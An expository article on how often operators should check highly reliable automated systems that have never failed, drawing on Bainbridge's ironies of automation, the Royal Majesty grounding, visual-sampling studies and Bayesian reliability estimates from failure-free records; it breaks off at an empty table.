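# How Often to Check a Highly Reliable System That Has Never Failed

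## Why a system that has never failed is hard to monitor

Monitoring means watching a machine or process to catch failures before they do harm. Much of this work falls to people who oversee automatic equipment, such as power-station operators, pilots and ships' officers. How often they should check is an old problem in engineering and psychology. If equipment breaks down occasionally, its past breakdowns give some indication of how often to check it. A system that has never failed gives much less, yet its first failure may be a disaster, and until then every check takes time and finds nothing.

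Suppose an automatic controller in a chemical plant regulates the temperature of a reactor vessel by opening and closing a cooling valve, and has run day and night for six years without a fault. The operator on shift in the control room also has to issue permits to maintenance crews, respond to alarms from older equipment, answer the telephone and fill in a log. To check the controller, she has to stop this work and spend two minutes comparing its temperature reading with a separate thermometer on the vessel. If she and her colleagues have done this every hour, they have spent about 1,750 hours on more than 52,000 comparisons and found no faults. How often should she check from now on?

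The plant is invented, but the situation is common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2025) describes the digital control systems in nuclear plants as generally reliable, but warns that their failure could affect operators' performance and plant safety.

### Terms

The operator's comparison is a *check* (or sample), which is one look at the system that can reveal whether it has failed or is failing. Reading the controller's own display may not count, because a controller with a stuck sensor would keep showing a normal temperature. The *checking interval*, T, is the time between consecutive checks, and the checking rate is 1/T.

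The *failure rate*, λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, assumed constant unless stated otherwise. At a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours, a controller that runs continuously fails about once in eleven years, and an operator who checks it every hour finds a new failure in about one check in 100,000. A *failure-free record* is a period of operation in which nobody has found a failure. Failures may still have occurred during that period, because some are *hidden*, meaning that nobody notices them until someone checks or they cause harm.

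The cost of a hidden failure depends on how the harm occurs. Suppose the controller drifts and keeps the vessel a few degrees too cool, so the plant makes spoiled product until someone notices. The loss then grows by a fixed amount per hour, the *loss rate*, d. If d is $2,000 an hour, a drift that the operator finds after five hours has cost $10,000.

Now suppose the cooling valve jams shut. The temperature climbs for forty minutes before the vessel bursts, and during that time the operator could still open a bypass by hand. Those forty minutes are the *detection window*, w, when a fault is visible and can still be corrected before harm. Catching the jam after five minutes is no better than catching it after thirty-five, provided the bypass still works in time. Missing the window results in the *accident loss*, K, a fixed amount. Either kind of loss has to be weighed against the *cost per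 check*, c, which here is two minutes of the operator's time and whatever other work she neglects meanwhile.

### Two rules that contradict each other

An operator who checks each piece of equipment in proportion to how often it fails will never check a controller that has never failed. The rule is a natural way to divide attention among many instruments, since a pump that trips twice a week needs more of it than one that trips twice a year. But if she stops checking the controller and the valve jams, she won't find out until the vessel bursts.

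The other natural rule, checking in proportion to how bad a failure would be, doesn't tell her how much checking is enough. A burst vessel could kill people, and two minutes of attention is trivial compared with that loss, so she should check at least every forty minutes. But the same reasoning would support checking every ten minutes, in case she misreads the thermometer once. If the detection window were one minute instead of forty, she could do nothing else all shift. She may also be responsible for a dozen other systems that could kill people, and the rule would require just as much attention for each of them.

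So the rate of checking has to depend on more than either rule includes. Reliability by itself may matter less than one would think. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation with one automated task among several, and in that model the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The psychologist Neville Moray called an observer who checks at the optimal rate "eutactic", but using the term requires a definition of optimal.

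### Why experience does not settle it

Drivers learn from practice how often to look in the mirror, but the operator learns very little this way about how often to check the controller. Until the first failure, her experience is the same whether she checks every hour, once a week or never. Each check that finds nothing gives her a reasonable basis for thinking the controller reliable and checking it less. Skipping a check also saves her two minutes, with no bad consequence until the controller fails.

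She also cannot tell from six clean years whether her system will never fail or just has not failed yet. A perfect controller would have that record, but so would about six in ten controllers that fail on average once in eleven years. The record is some evidence of reliability, and she can calculate how much. Hidden failures make the problem worse, because the record still looks clean after the system has failed.

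### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how people end up monitoring automatic systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate. Mostly that means monitoring whether the automatic system is working correctly, and taking over or calling for help when it is not. The irony is that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than a person can, and then ask a person to judge whether it is doing the job well.

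Bainbridge did not think people could do this by watching. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring for unlikely abnormalities. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators will not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

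She was also sceptical of the obvious remedies. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Designers could make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, but the operators would then stop trusting it. She saw no role for a human check in failures that run their course within seconds. In her view, the plant needs a reliable automatic response to these, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The severity rule is therefore unworkable in its extreme form, because it would require continuous watching that nobody can sustain.

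A long run without failures also weakens the operator's ability to respond when a check finds a problem. Manual skills decay without use, and people have more trouble recalling knowledge they rarely need. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument, mainly about process industries, and she ran no experiment of her own. It is unclear how far the half-hour limit applies in a real control room. *Finishing the Interface Design* describes how Roth and her colleagues observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants during normal running. They found that monitoring looked more like problem-solving than like a vigilance task. The operators devised ways to suppress meaningless changes on their displays, make important information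 stand out and create information that the designers had not provided. This is good reason to think that operators monitor actively. It is weaker evidence about how they monitor a controller that never does anything unusual, because a busy operator looking for trouble has little reason to check it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch judged that the problems she raised were still unresolved after more than three decades of research. He read her argument as resting on the premise that any system can fail.

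### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) allows an unusually exact account of what the officers did and did not check.

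The ship's autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver. At 12:52 on 9 June, about 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed, and calculated the position from the last satellite fix and the ship's speed and heading, with no correction for wind or current. It gave a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm, in a chart room behind the bridge console. It then showed SOL and DR in small letters beside the coordinates, meaning that it had no satellite position and was on dead reckoning. The autopilot did not detect the change, and its map kept showing the ship on course while an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off course.

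The failure stayed hidden for about 33½ hours, according to the times in the ship's records. (The NTSB gives more than 34, which fits the time since the ship left the pier.) Throughout that time, the officers appeared to be checking the ship's position. The owner, Majesty Cruise Line, had instructed them in writing to check it at least every 30 minutes, but had not said how, and the master had them plot it on a chart every hour. For each plot, they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The chart agreed with the autopilot's map because both relied on the same faulty source. The letters SOL and DR were in front of the officers as they copied the numbers, and they knew what the letters meant, but all three watch officers testified that they had not seen them, which closely matches Bainbridge's remark about logs.

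Comparing the GPS position with the ship's Loran-C receiver, which fixes a position independently from radio stations on land, would have exposed the fault. The navigator expected the two systems to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the American coast. He had compared them about twenty minutes before the cable failed, and they agreed. When the master had both receivers read after the grounding, the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles and the Loran-C position was correct. If the ship drifted steadily, the gap grew by about half a mile an hour and was around ten miles by the second morning.

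The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found their positions a mile apart. This is difficult to believe, because about an hour later the ship passed a buoy that was probably 15 miles from the one he took it for. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems on the voyage. The second officer, who had the last watch, said it was not his practice.

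Two alarms should have made up for this, but neither sounded. The autopilot had an alarm for a doubtful position, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass inputs, so the two positions could hardly differ. Earlier lapses in the GPS signal, which usually lasted a few minutes, had tended to set this alarm off, so the officers probably took its silence to mean that the GPS was working. They normally set the depth alarm to sound at less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was set to 0, the setting for harbour, and nobody noticed during the voyage. At 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

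The officers were competent, but they had given up the old practice of using two independent sources. The NTSB concluded that they may have believed GPS had made it unnecessary by proving reliable over three and a half years. The second officer had been aboard for less than six weeks, so most of the record he relied on came from other people's experience. When the master asked him whether he had seen the next buoy in the channel, he said yes. He later testified that he had not seen it but had "checked the GPS and was on track", so the master's check on him also depended on the failed GPS. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system."

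The grounding injured no one but cost about $7 million, $2 million in hull damage and the rest in lost revenue. It was an accident loss as defined above, because the drift did no damage until the ship reached the shoals, and the detection window was more than a day long. Eight four-hour watches began after the cable failed. One comparison with Loran-C at the start of each would have been far less work than the hourly plotting. The earliest discrepancies might have looked like ordinary disagreement between the two systems, because Loran-C was less accurate around Bermuda, but by the second day the error was far too large to explain that way.

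## What counts as the right rate of checking

One comparison with Loran-C on each watch would have saved the *Royal Majesty*, but that does not make once a watch the right rate. After an accident it is easy to find a check that would have prevented it. The officers also had the rest of the ship to look after. Anyone who says they checked the GPS too seldom has to say how often they should have checked it, without knowing that the cable would come loose.

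Experimenters had been giving people several tasks at once, one of them automated, and calling them complacent if they overlooked many of the automation's malfunctions. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that anyone with several things to watch will overlook some failures, however well they divide their attention. Moray took the argument further in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003).

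### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

People can look in only one place at a time. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) worked out that an observer with a single gauge and no distractions would catch almost everything that happened on it. With two or more gauges, one will sometimes need checking while the observer is busy with another, and the event may be over before the observer gets to it.

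Suppose that, given everything else a plant operator has to do, the optimal rate for checking her reactor controller is once an hour. If the cooling valve jams, she has forty minutes to notice before the vessel bursts. For a jam at a random moment, there is a two-in-three chance that her next check comes in time. Otherwise the vessel bursts, even though she was checking at the right rate. A colleague who checks once a day has only a 3% chance of catching the jam, but if it happens just before his daily check, he will catch it and seem more careful than she is.

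A missed jam is therefore only weak evidence of too little checking. If an investigator thought beforehand that hourly and daily checking were equally likely, the burst vessel would raise the probability of daily checking from 50% to about 74%. A record of when the operator checked would be far better evidence.

Moray accordingly defined his terms by how often people look rather than by what they catch. An observer who checks less often than the optimal rate is *complacent*, one who checks at that rate is *eutactic* (from the Greek for "well ordered"), and one who checks more often is *sceptical*. If the optimal rate is once an hour, an operator who checks every four hours is complacent, even if nothing ever goes wrong. An operator who checks every ten minutes is sceptical, and her other work suffers. Some later papers misprint "eutactic" as "eutectic", a metallurgist's term for the mixture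 of metals with the lowest melting point.

These definitions do not depend on the observer's state of mind, but they do require each look to be a real check. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* were not real checks, so the officers' checking rate for the GPS was close to zero. The optimal rate is unlikely to have been that low, because a comparison took so little time, so the officers were probably complacent by Moray's definition.

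### A scientific concept or a label for blame

Some researchers doubt that complacency is a scientific concept. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that it explains nothing. Complacency is given as the reason an operator missed a failure, but the evidence that he was complacent is that he missed it, so no observation could prove the explanation wrong. They also complained that researchers define complacency by substituting another label, such as overconfidence, instead of breaking it down into anything measurable.

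Definitions of complacency vary a good deal. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who found it defined in terms of boredom, overconfidence, contentment, a low index of suspicion, workload and trust, among other things. She found little scientific agreement on what complacency is or how it develops.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They argued that the concept of trust in automation is supported by many experiments and yields predictions that could prove false. They treated complacency as one consequence of this trust. One such prediction appears in a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's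 attention. This conclusion would be wrong if people overlooked just as many failures when they had only the automation to watch.

The finding that people overlook more failures when busy is a fair answer to the charge that nothing could count against the concept of complacency. But it does not show that people check too seldom, because an observer who divided attention perfectly would also overlook more failures when busy. Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition addresses this problem by requiring monitoring below some standard or optimal rate, with a visible effect on performance. Complacency defined this way is measurable if someone can supply that rate.

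Accident investigators seldom say what rate of checking would have been right. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and near misses among track workers going back to 2005, and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. Aerossurance suggests that investigators may have used it as a convenient label. In a near miss close to Doncaster in May 2015, the whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. They had already walked back from the site once that day with trains running and come to no harm, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. That assumption explains their decision without any appeal to complacency. They took one safe walk as evidence that the walk was safe, and the operator of a plant that has never failed faces the same problem with a much longer record.

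Moray and Inagaki were worried partly about justice. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, when the fault may lie in the system's design. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, similarly complain that vigilance reliably declines but organisations still assign monitoring work as if it did not. Innes-Jones would drop the word "complacency" and ask instead whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. This is a better question for an investigator, since training might correct a misperception but would do little about a risk taken knowingly. However, answering it does not give a rate of checking.

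### The sampling theorem

Moray proposed deriving the optimal rate from the sampling theorem of Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, a result in communications engineering. The theorem applies to a quantity that varies continuously, such as the reading on a gauge. Any such variation is a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies. If the highest frequency is W cycles per second, someone who reads the gauge at regular intervals needs at least 2W readings per second to reconstruct the whole movement.

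Take a gauge that varies at up to 0.1 cycles per second, so that its fastest swing up and back takes ten seconds. Twice 0.1 is 0.2 looks per second, or one look every five seconds. An observer who looked only every ten seconds could catch the pointer at the same place in its swing each time and conclude that it was not moving. (Strictly, the looks must come slightly more often than every five seconds, because an observer could by bad luck catch a pure ten-second wave at its midpoint on every look.)

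The theorem gives an optimal rate of looking, below which the observer loses information and above which they gain none. This rate depends on the gauge, not on the observer's character. The theorem also implies a limit on how much one person can watch. Senders and colleagues took the average look at an aircraft instrument to last 0.4 seconds, including eye movement, so a person can manage 2.5 looks per second. Each cycle requires two looks, so the highest frequencies of all the gauges can add up to no more than 1.25 cycles per second.

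### Senders's gauges

John Senders, an American psychologist, tested whether people look at gauges as often as the theorem requires. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes his first experiment, which he published in 1964 from data he had gathered about ten years earlier. Five students watched four gauges whose pointers moved at random, with highest frequencies of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day for thirty days, and a camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with W, with a slope of 2.44 compared with the theorem's prediction of 2.

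His second series, with six gauges, agreed less well. Five high-school students trained for about ten hours before Senders filmed them for ten or eleven minutes each. He had chosen the frequencies to add up to 1.20 cycles per second, very nearly a full load. One gauge failed during one student's session and the camera ran at the wrong speed during another's, so the main results of the first experiment in the series come from three students. The table's last column allows for repeated looks at the same gauge, which could not be told apart on film.

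| Highest frequency of gauge (cycles per second) | Time between looks by the theorem (seconds) | Time between looks found by Senders and colleagues (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.32 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.03 | 16.7 | 4.5 |

The students looked at the fastest gauge a little too seldom and at the slowest almost four times as often as the theorem required. The slope was 1.34. In Moray's terms they were sceptical about the slow gauges, but Senders suggested a reason that makes this look sensible. The theorem assumes that an observer remembers every reading perfectly, but uncertainty about a gauge grows both because the pointer moves and because the observer forgets the last reading. Forgetting matters more over seventeen seconds, with five other gauges to read.

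Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-gauge experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos with Senders's six frequencies and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed a crossing. Looks per second rose with W at a slope of 0.61 to 0.68, close to the 0.61 in Senders's data without correction for repeated looks. The students caught only about half of the crossings overall, and 31% on the slowest gauge. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation for so many misses, because watching the gauges was the students' only task and each video lasted just 90 seconds.

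The eye tracker also showed that the students did not look at the regular intervals the theorem assumes. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a gauge when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. Senders had expected this. Most people who watch instruments want to know whether the pointer is outside its limits, rather than to reconstruct its movement, so a pointer that was close to the limit a moment ago needs another look soon.

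His colleague Mario Grignetti turned this idea into a formula, which appears in the 1966 report. Let L be the limit and Y the last reading, both measured from the gauge's average position. Just after a reading inside the limit, the chance that the pointer is outside is close to zero, and then it rises. Grignetti's observer looks again when the chance has reached the level it would have if there had been no recent reading at all. For a reading between the average and the limit, that happens when the correlation between the pointer's position at the last look and its position now has fallen to

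r = 2LY / (L² + Y²)

If the last reading was halfway to the limit, r is 0.8, and the next check is due while the old reading still predicts the new one well. If the last reading was exactly average, r is 0, and the observer can wait until the old reading no longer helps predict the new one. A controller that gives an exactly average reading every time would therefore always get the longest wait the formula allows.

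Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, called the good fit in the first experiment somewhat fortuitous, which is another reason not to make too much of it. The students' task was to spot crossings, which is not the task the theorem describes. The two tasks happened to call for similar looking because all four pointers swung equally widely and had the same limits. Senders acknowledged this. If one gauge's limit had been far outside its normal range, a sensible observer would have looked at it less than at another gauge of the same speed. A reliable controller resembles that gauge because its readings almost never come near a limit.

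### A gauge that stopped moving

One student's session, which was spoiled by a fault, is the closest these experiments come to the plant operator's situation. The fastest gauge, at 0.48 cycles per second, received no signal while the camera was running, so its pointer did not move. According to the theorem, this gauge needed 58 looks a minute when it was working. The student looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second, 9 in the third and not at all in the tenth. She spread the time she saved fairly evenly over the other five gauges, although she was already looking at them as often as she needed to.

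Senders and colleagues compared this to the extinction of a learned response, in which an animal gradually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. The student at first expected that the gauge might move, but after ten minutes she apparently no longer did. This was one person in one accidental session, and a pointer that never moves is duller to watch than a working controller. Still, the theorem calls for sampling at twice a signal's highest frequency, which is zero for a signal that does not vary. By that standard she was right to stop looking, even though this was the only broken gauge on the panel.

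### Where the theorem fails

If a controller works normally for six years and then jams, a plot of its state is a flat line with a single step at the end. Before the step, the highest frequency in the record is zero, so the theorem gives a checking rate of zero. The step itself contains frequencies with no upper limit, so no finite rate would be enough to reconstruct it. But the operator doesn't need to reconstruct the step. One look at any time in the forty minutes between the jam and the explosion would be enough, and the calculation doesn't take that interval into account.

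Applying the theorem to failures instead of waves does not give a usable rate of checking. If the controller fails on average once in 100,000 hours, twice that frequency is one check every 50,000 hours, or about every five years and eight months. That interval is far too long for a valve that can burst a vessel in forty minutes. The operator also does not know this failure rate. She knows only that the controller has not failed yet, and a frequency estimated from that record alone is zero.

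Parasuraman and Manzey raised two more general objections to Moray's proposal. The first is that the frequencies are hard to compute for real equipment. Senders knew the frequencies of his gauges because he built the signals himself, but the readings in a control room depend on the weather, the load on the plant and what the operators are doing. The second is that different observers may need different rates for the same gauge. Eisma and colleagues point out that someone who can see a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W looks per second, half as many as someone who sees only its position.

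Their more serious objection is that the theorem leaves out both the cost of looking and the value of what the observer might find. If the readings on two gauges change equally fast, it gives both the same rate, even if one shows the reactor's temperature and the other the temperature of the staff canteen's freezer. Senders's experiments could not reveal this weakness because all their gauges were equally important. Several researchers had already included costs in the calculation. Sheridan did so in 1970, and the engineer Jaime Carbonell proposed that an observer should look next at the instrument with the greatest risk, meaning the chance that it has crossed its limit combined with the cost if it has. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also uses a cost function.

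### The SEEV model

Parasuraman and Manzey preferred a model that Wickens and his colleagues had developed to predict where pilots look. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings, and effort is how far the observer has to move his or her eyes or head to see it. Expectancy is how often the observer expects something to change there, and value is how much it matters to notice the change. In its usual form the model adds them up, each with its own weight:

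attention to a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Experiments support each of the four terms. Eisma and colleagues showed the effect of effort by moving the gauges between videos. The number of looks per second rose with W at a slope of 1.00 when the fast gauges were in the middle of the panel, but at a slope of only 0.44 when they were at the outer edges, the layout that required the most eye movement. They also describe experiments by Michael Fleetwood in which people changed how long they looked at a gauge when he changed the points they could earn from it, made it flash, or imposed a delay before they could see it.

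SEEV's separate terms also help clarify an old disagreement about why pilots look at some instruments more than others. Around 1950, Paul Fitts and his colleagues filmed the eyes of 40 pilots during landings and concluded that pilots look most often at the most important instruments. Moray later suggested that those instruments might simply have had the fastest-moving pointers. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because Fitts did not record how the pointers moved. In SEEV, Fitts's explanation is about value and Moray's is about expectancy, and an experimenter can vary the two independently.

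One weakness of SEEV as a way to find the right rate of checking is that it began as a description of where people do look, with weights fitted to their behaviour. Salience and effort in particular are poor reasons for checking a hazardous system. The plant operator's controller has a steady display that never attracts attention, and checking it takes effort, so she is likely to neglect it on both counts, though neither has anything to do with how likely the valve is to jam. Effort deserves some weight because checking takes time, but a flashing light on a trivial instrument is no reason to check it more often. The other two terms, expectancy and value, correspond to the plant operator's two contradictory rules, checking by frequency of failure and checking by severity.

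Whether SEEV adds expectancy and value or multiplies them makes a great difference for an event that nobody has ever seen. Eisma and colleagues treat expectancy as equivalent to the frequency of change or of events, which is zero for a controller that has never failed. In the version that adds the terms, the operator still gives the controller some attention because of the value term. But the amount is the same whether the controller is likely to fail next month or in ten thousand years, so this is the severity rule again. Other versions of the model multiply expectancy by value, which is closer to how an insurer would calculate expected loss, by multiplying the probability of an accident by its cost. But when expectancy is zero, the product is zero however large the loss, and the operator would never check the controller.

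The multiplication is sound, but setting expectancy to zero is a mistake. The operator can instead use the probability that the controller will fail during her next shift, rather than a count of observed failures. After six years without a failure, that probability is small but not zero.

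## What a failure-free record shows about the next failure

That small probability depends partly on the six years without a failure and partly on what the operator had reason to believe about the controller before it started running. The effect of the six years is easier to calculate.

### The rule of three

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a 37% chance of getting through its first 10,000 hours. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, and statisticians usually stop believing in a rate when the chance falls below 5%. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives λt = ln 20, or 2.996, so the highest believable rate is about

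λ = 3 / t

This is the rule of three. After 10,000 hours without a failure, it excludes only failure rates above 3 in 10,000 per hour. The plant operator's controller has run for about 52,600 hours, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 5.7 in 100,000 per hour, or about one failure every two years. At that rate, the chance of a failure in her next eight-hour shift would be about 1 in 2,200.

The bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the record. A controller with a higher rate would have had less than one chance in twenty of running this long without failing. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, since a perfect controller would have the same bound after six years. It also doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being lower.

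The bound also improves slowly, because halving it takes twice as many hours without a failure. The usual requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that figure, one machine would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing.

### Why the answer depends on prior belief

The operator needs an assumption about the controller's chance of failure before its first shift to get a probability for the next shift rather than a bound. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every possible chance of success as equally likely before the first trial. Under this assumption, the probability of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a result known as the rule of succession. The controller has run for about 6,570 shifts without failing, so its chance of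 failing in the next one is about 1 in 6,600. But Laplace's assumption also implies that the controller had an even chance of failing in its first shift, which its installers would not have believed.

Statisticians call such a starting belief a *prior*. For a failure rate, a convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. It describes an observer who believes as much about the system as if he or she had already seen a failures in b hours (a need not be a whole number). After t clean hours, the estimates are

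estimated failure rate = a / (b + t)

chance of h more clean hours = ((b + t) / (b + t + h))^a

An observer who thinks every failure rate is equally likely has a = 1 and b = 0. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for this observer, a failure-free record gives a 50% chance of another failure-free period of the same length. Six years without a failure give a 50% chance of six more, and a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a record of a billion hours without a failure.

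A second observer, who leans towards very low rates, might have a = 0.1 and b = 0. This observer's estimate is a tenth of the first observer's, and stays so however long the controller runs without failing. Failures would bring the two estimates closer together. If the controller had failed once in the six years, they would have been (1 + 1)/t and (0.1 + 1)/t, which differ by a factor of only 1.8. After ten failures they would differ by 9%.

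Assuming no prior knowledge doesn't avoid the problem either. The standard way to represent ignorance is to make a and b both very small, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this doesn't work when there are no failures. The estimated failure rate then drops to almost zero after a single failure-free hour.

To draw a strong conclusion from a short test, an engineer must already believe something nearly as strong. Suppose the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the engineer can test it for only a thousand. A gamma prior on the failure rate with a = 0.11 and b = 837 puts that chance at 50% after a failure-free test, but it already put it at 46% before the test, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

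### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can limit this dependence by using only the parts of a prior that evidence supports. The assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "there is a 90% probability that this software fails less than once in 10,000 uses", but not a complete prior. Many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer and reports that answer. Its purpose, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), is to prevent dangerously optimistic claims.

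The amount of failure-free operation needed to trust a system can depend heavily on the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered software that must have a 99% chance of correctly handling its next 46 demands (occasions when it has to act). With Laplace's prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million demands, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the most pessimistic prior that matches those three probabilities, the software needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

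The assessor still has to supply the ranges and their probabilities, and a prior that is cautious for one question can be too optimistic for another. Suppose an assessor assumes that the software, if it has a fault, fails on half of all demands. This is pessimistic about how often faulty software fails, but after ten demands without a failure, it makes a fault seem very unlikely.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

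In 1993, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could support a figure like one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system that met the requirement on ten-hour flights. The wait was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

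There are two possible shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance of two failing together is tiny. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing could not prove independence for a very reliable system either, because two versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably show no joint failure in a century of testing.

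Butler and Finelli found an exception. The expected wait falls to 16 days if a test takes a tenth of a second and the system has to respond only once a month. An emergency shutdown system might respond almost that rarely, but a controller that adjusts a valve all day does not.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the way debugging slows down. In one command-and-control system, the testing time was 22 times the mean time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testing first found the faults that caused frequent failures, and the remaining faults rarely caused failures and took longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, nobody would know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. They suggested designing plants so that no computer has to be that reliable. British nuclear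 guidelines, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the argument still held, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With enough tests, the main doubt becomes whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, which other writers had put at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the figure for the Sizewell B nuclear plant twenty years earlier.

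Some engineers argued that because such figures cannot be proved, nobody should ask for them. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because without probabilities engineers cannot settle which engineering practices give better assurance. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

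### The possibility that the system is perfect

All the estimates so far assume that the controller will fail eventually. A valve will because it wears out, but software doesn't, and a simple enough program may contain no dangerous fault and so never fail dangerously. Bertolino and Strigini describe a long-running dispute between a "statistical" camp, which wants failure rates from realistic testing, and a "perfectionist" camp, which wants convincing signs that the software has no defects. The two kinds of evidence can be combined.

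Let p be the probability, before the record begins, that the program is perfect, and λ its failure rate if it is not. After t clean hours, Bayes' theorem gives

probability of perfection = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λt))

A long clean record is good evidence against frequent failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose the operator starts with a 0.5 probability that the program is perfect and thinks an imperfect program would fail once in 10,000 hours on average. The probability of perfection rises to 0.73 after 10,000 clean hours and to 0.99 after 50,000, or about six years of continuous operation. But if an imperfect program would fail only once in a million hours, 50,000 clean hours raise the probability to just 0.51.

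A probability of perfection also sets a minimum for long-range predictions of survival. With a gamma prior, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the period gets longer, but with a 90% probability of perfection it never falls below 90%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubted that users or regulators would accept such a claim alone, since the program might fail often if it is imperfect. They therefore combined the probability of perfection with the failure-free record and, to avoid guessing the failure rate λ, looked for the value that gives the worst prediction.

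After a failure-free record, the most dangerous failure rate is in the middle of the range. A program that failed often would already have failed, and one that almost never fails is unlikely to fail in the next period. For example, suppose a safety system starts with a 50% probability of being fault-free, and a car fleet runs for a year without the system failing. The chance of another year without a failure is then more than 80%, whatever the failure rate would be if the system had a fault. With a starting probability of 90%, the chance is more than 95%.

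The table applies these methods to the plant operator's controller, treating it for this purpose as a piece of software that might be perfect.

| Assumption | Chance of failure in next shift | Chance of failure in next year |
|---|---|---|
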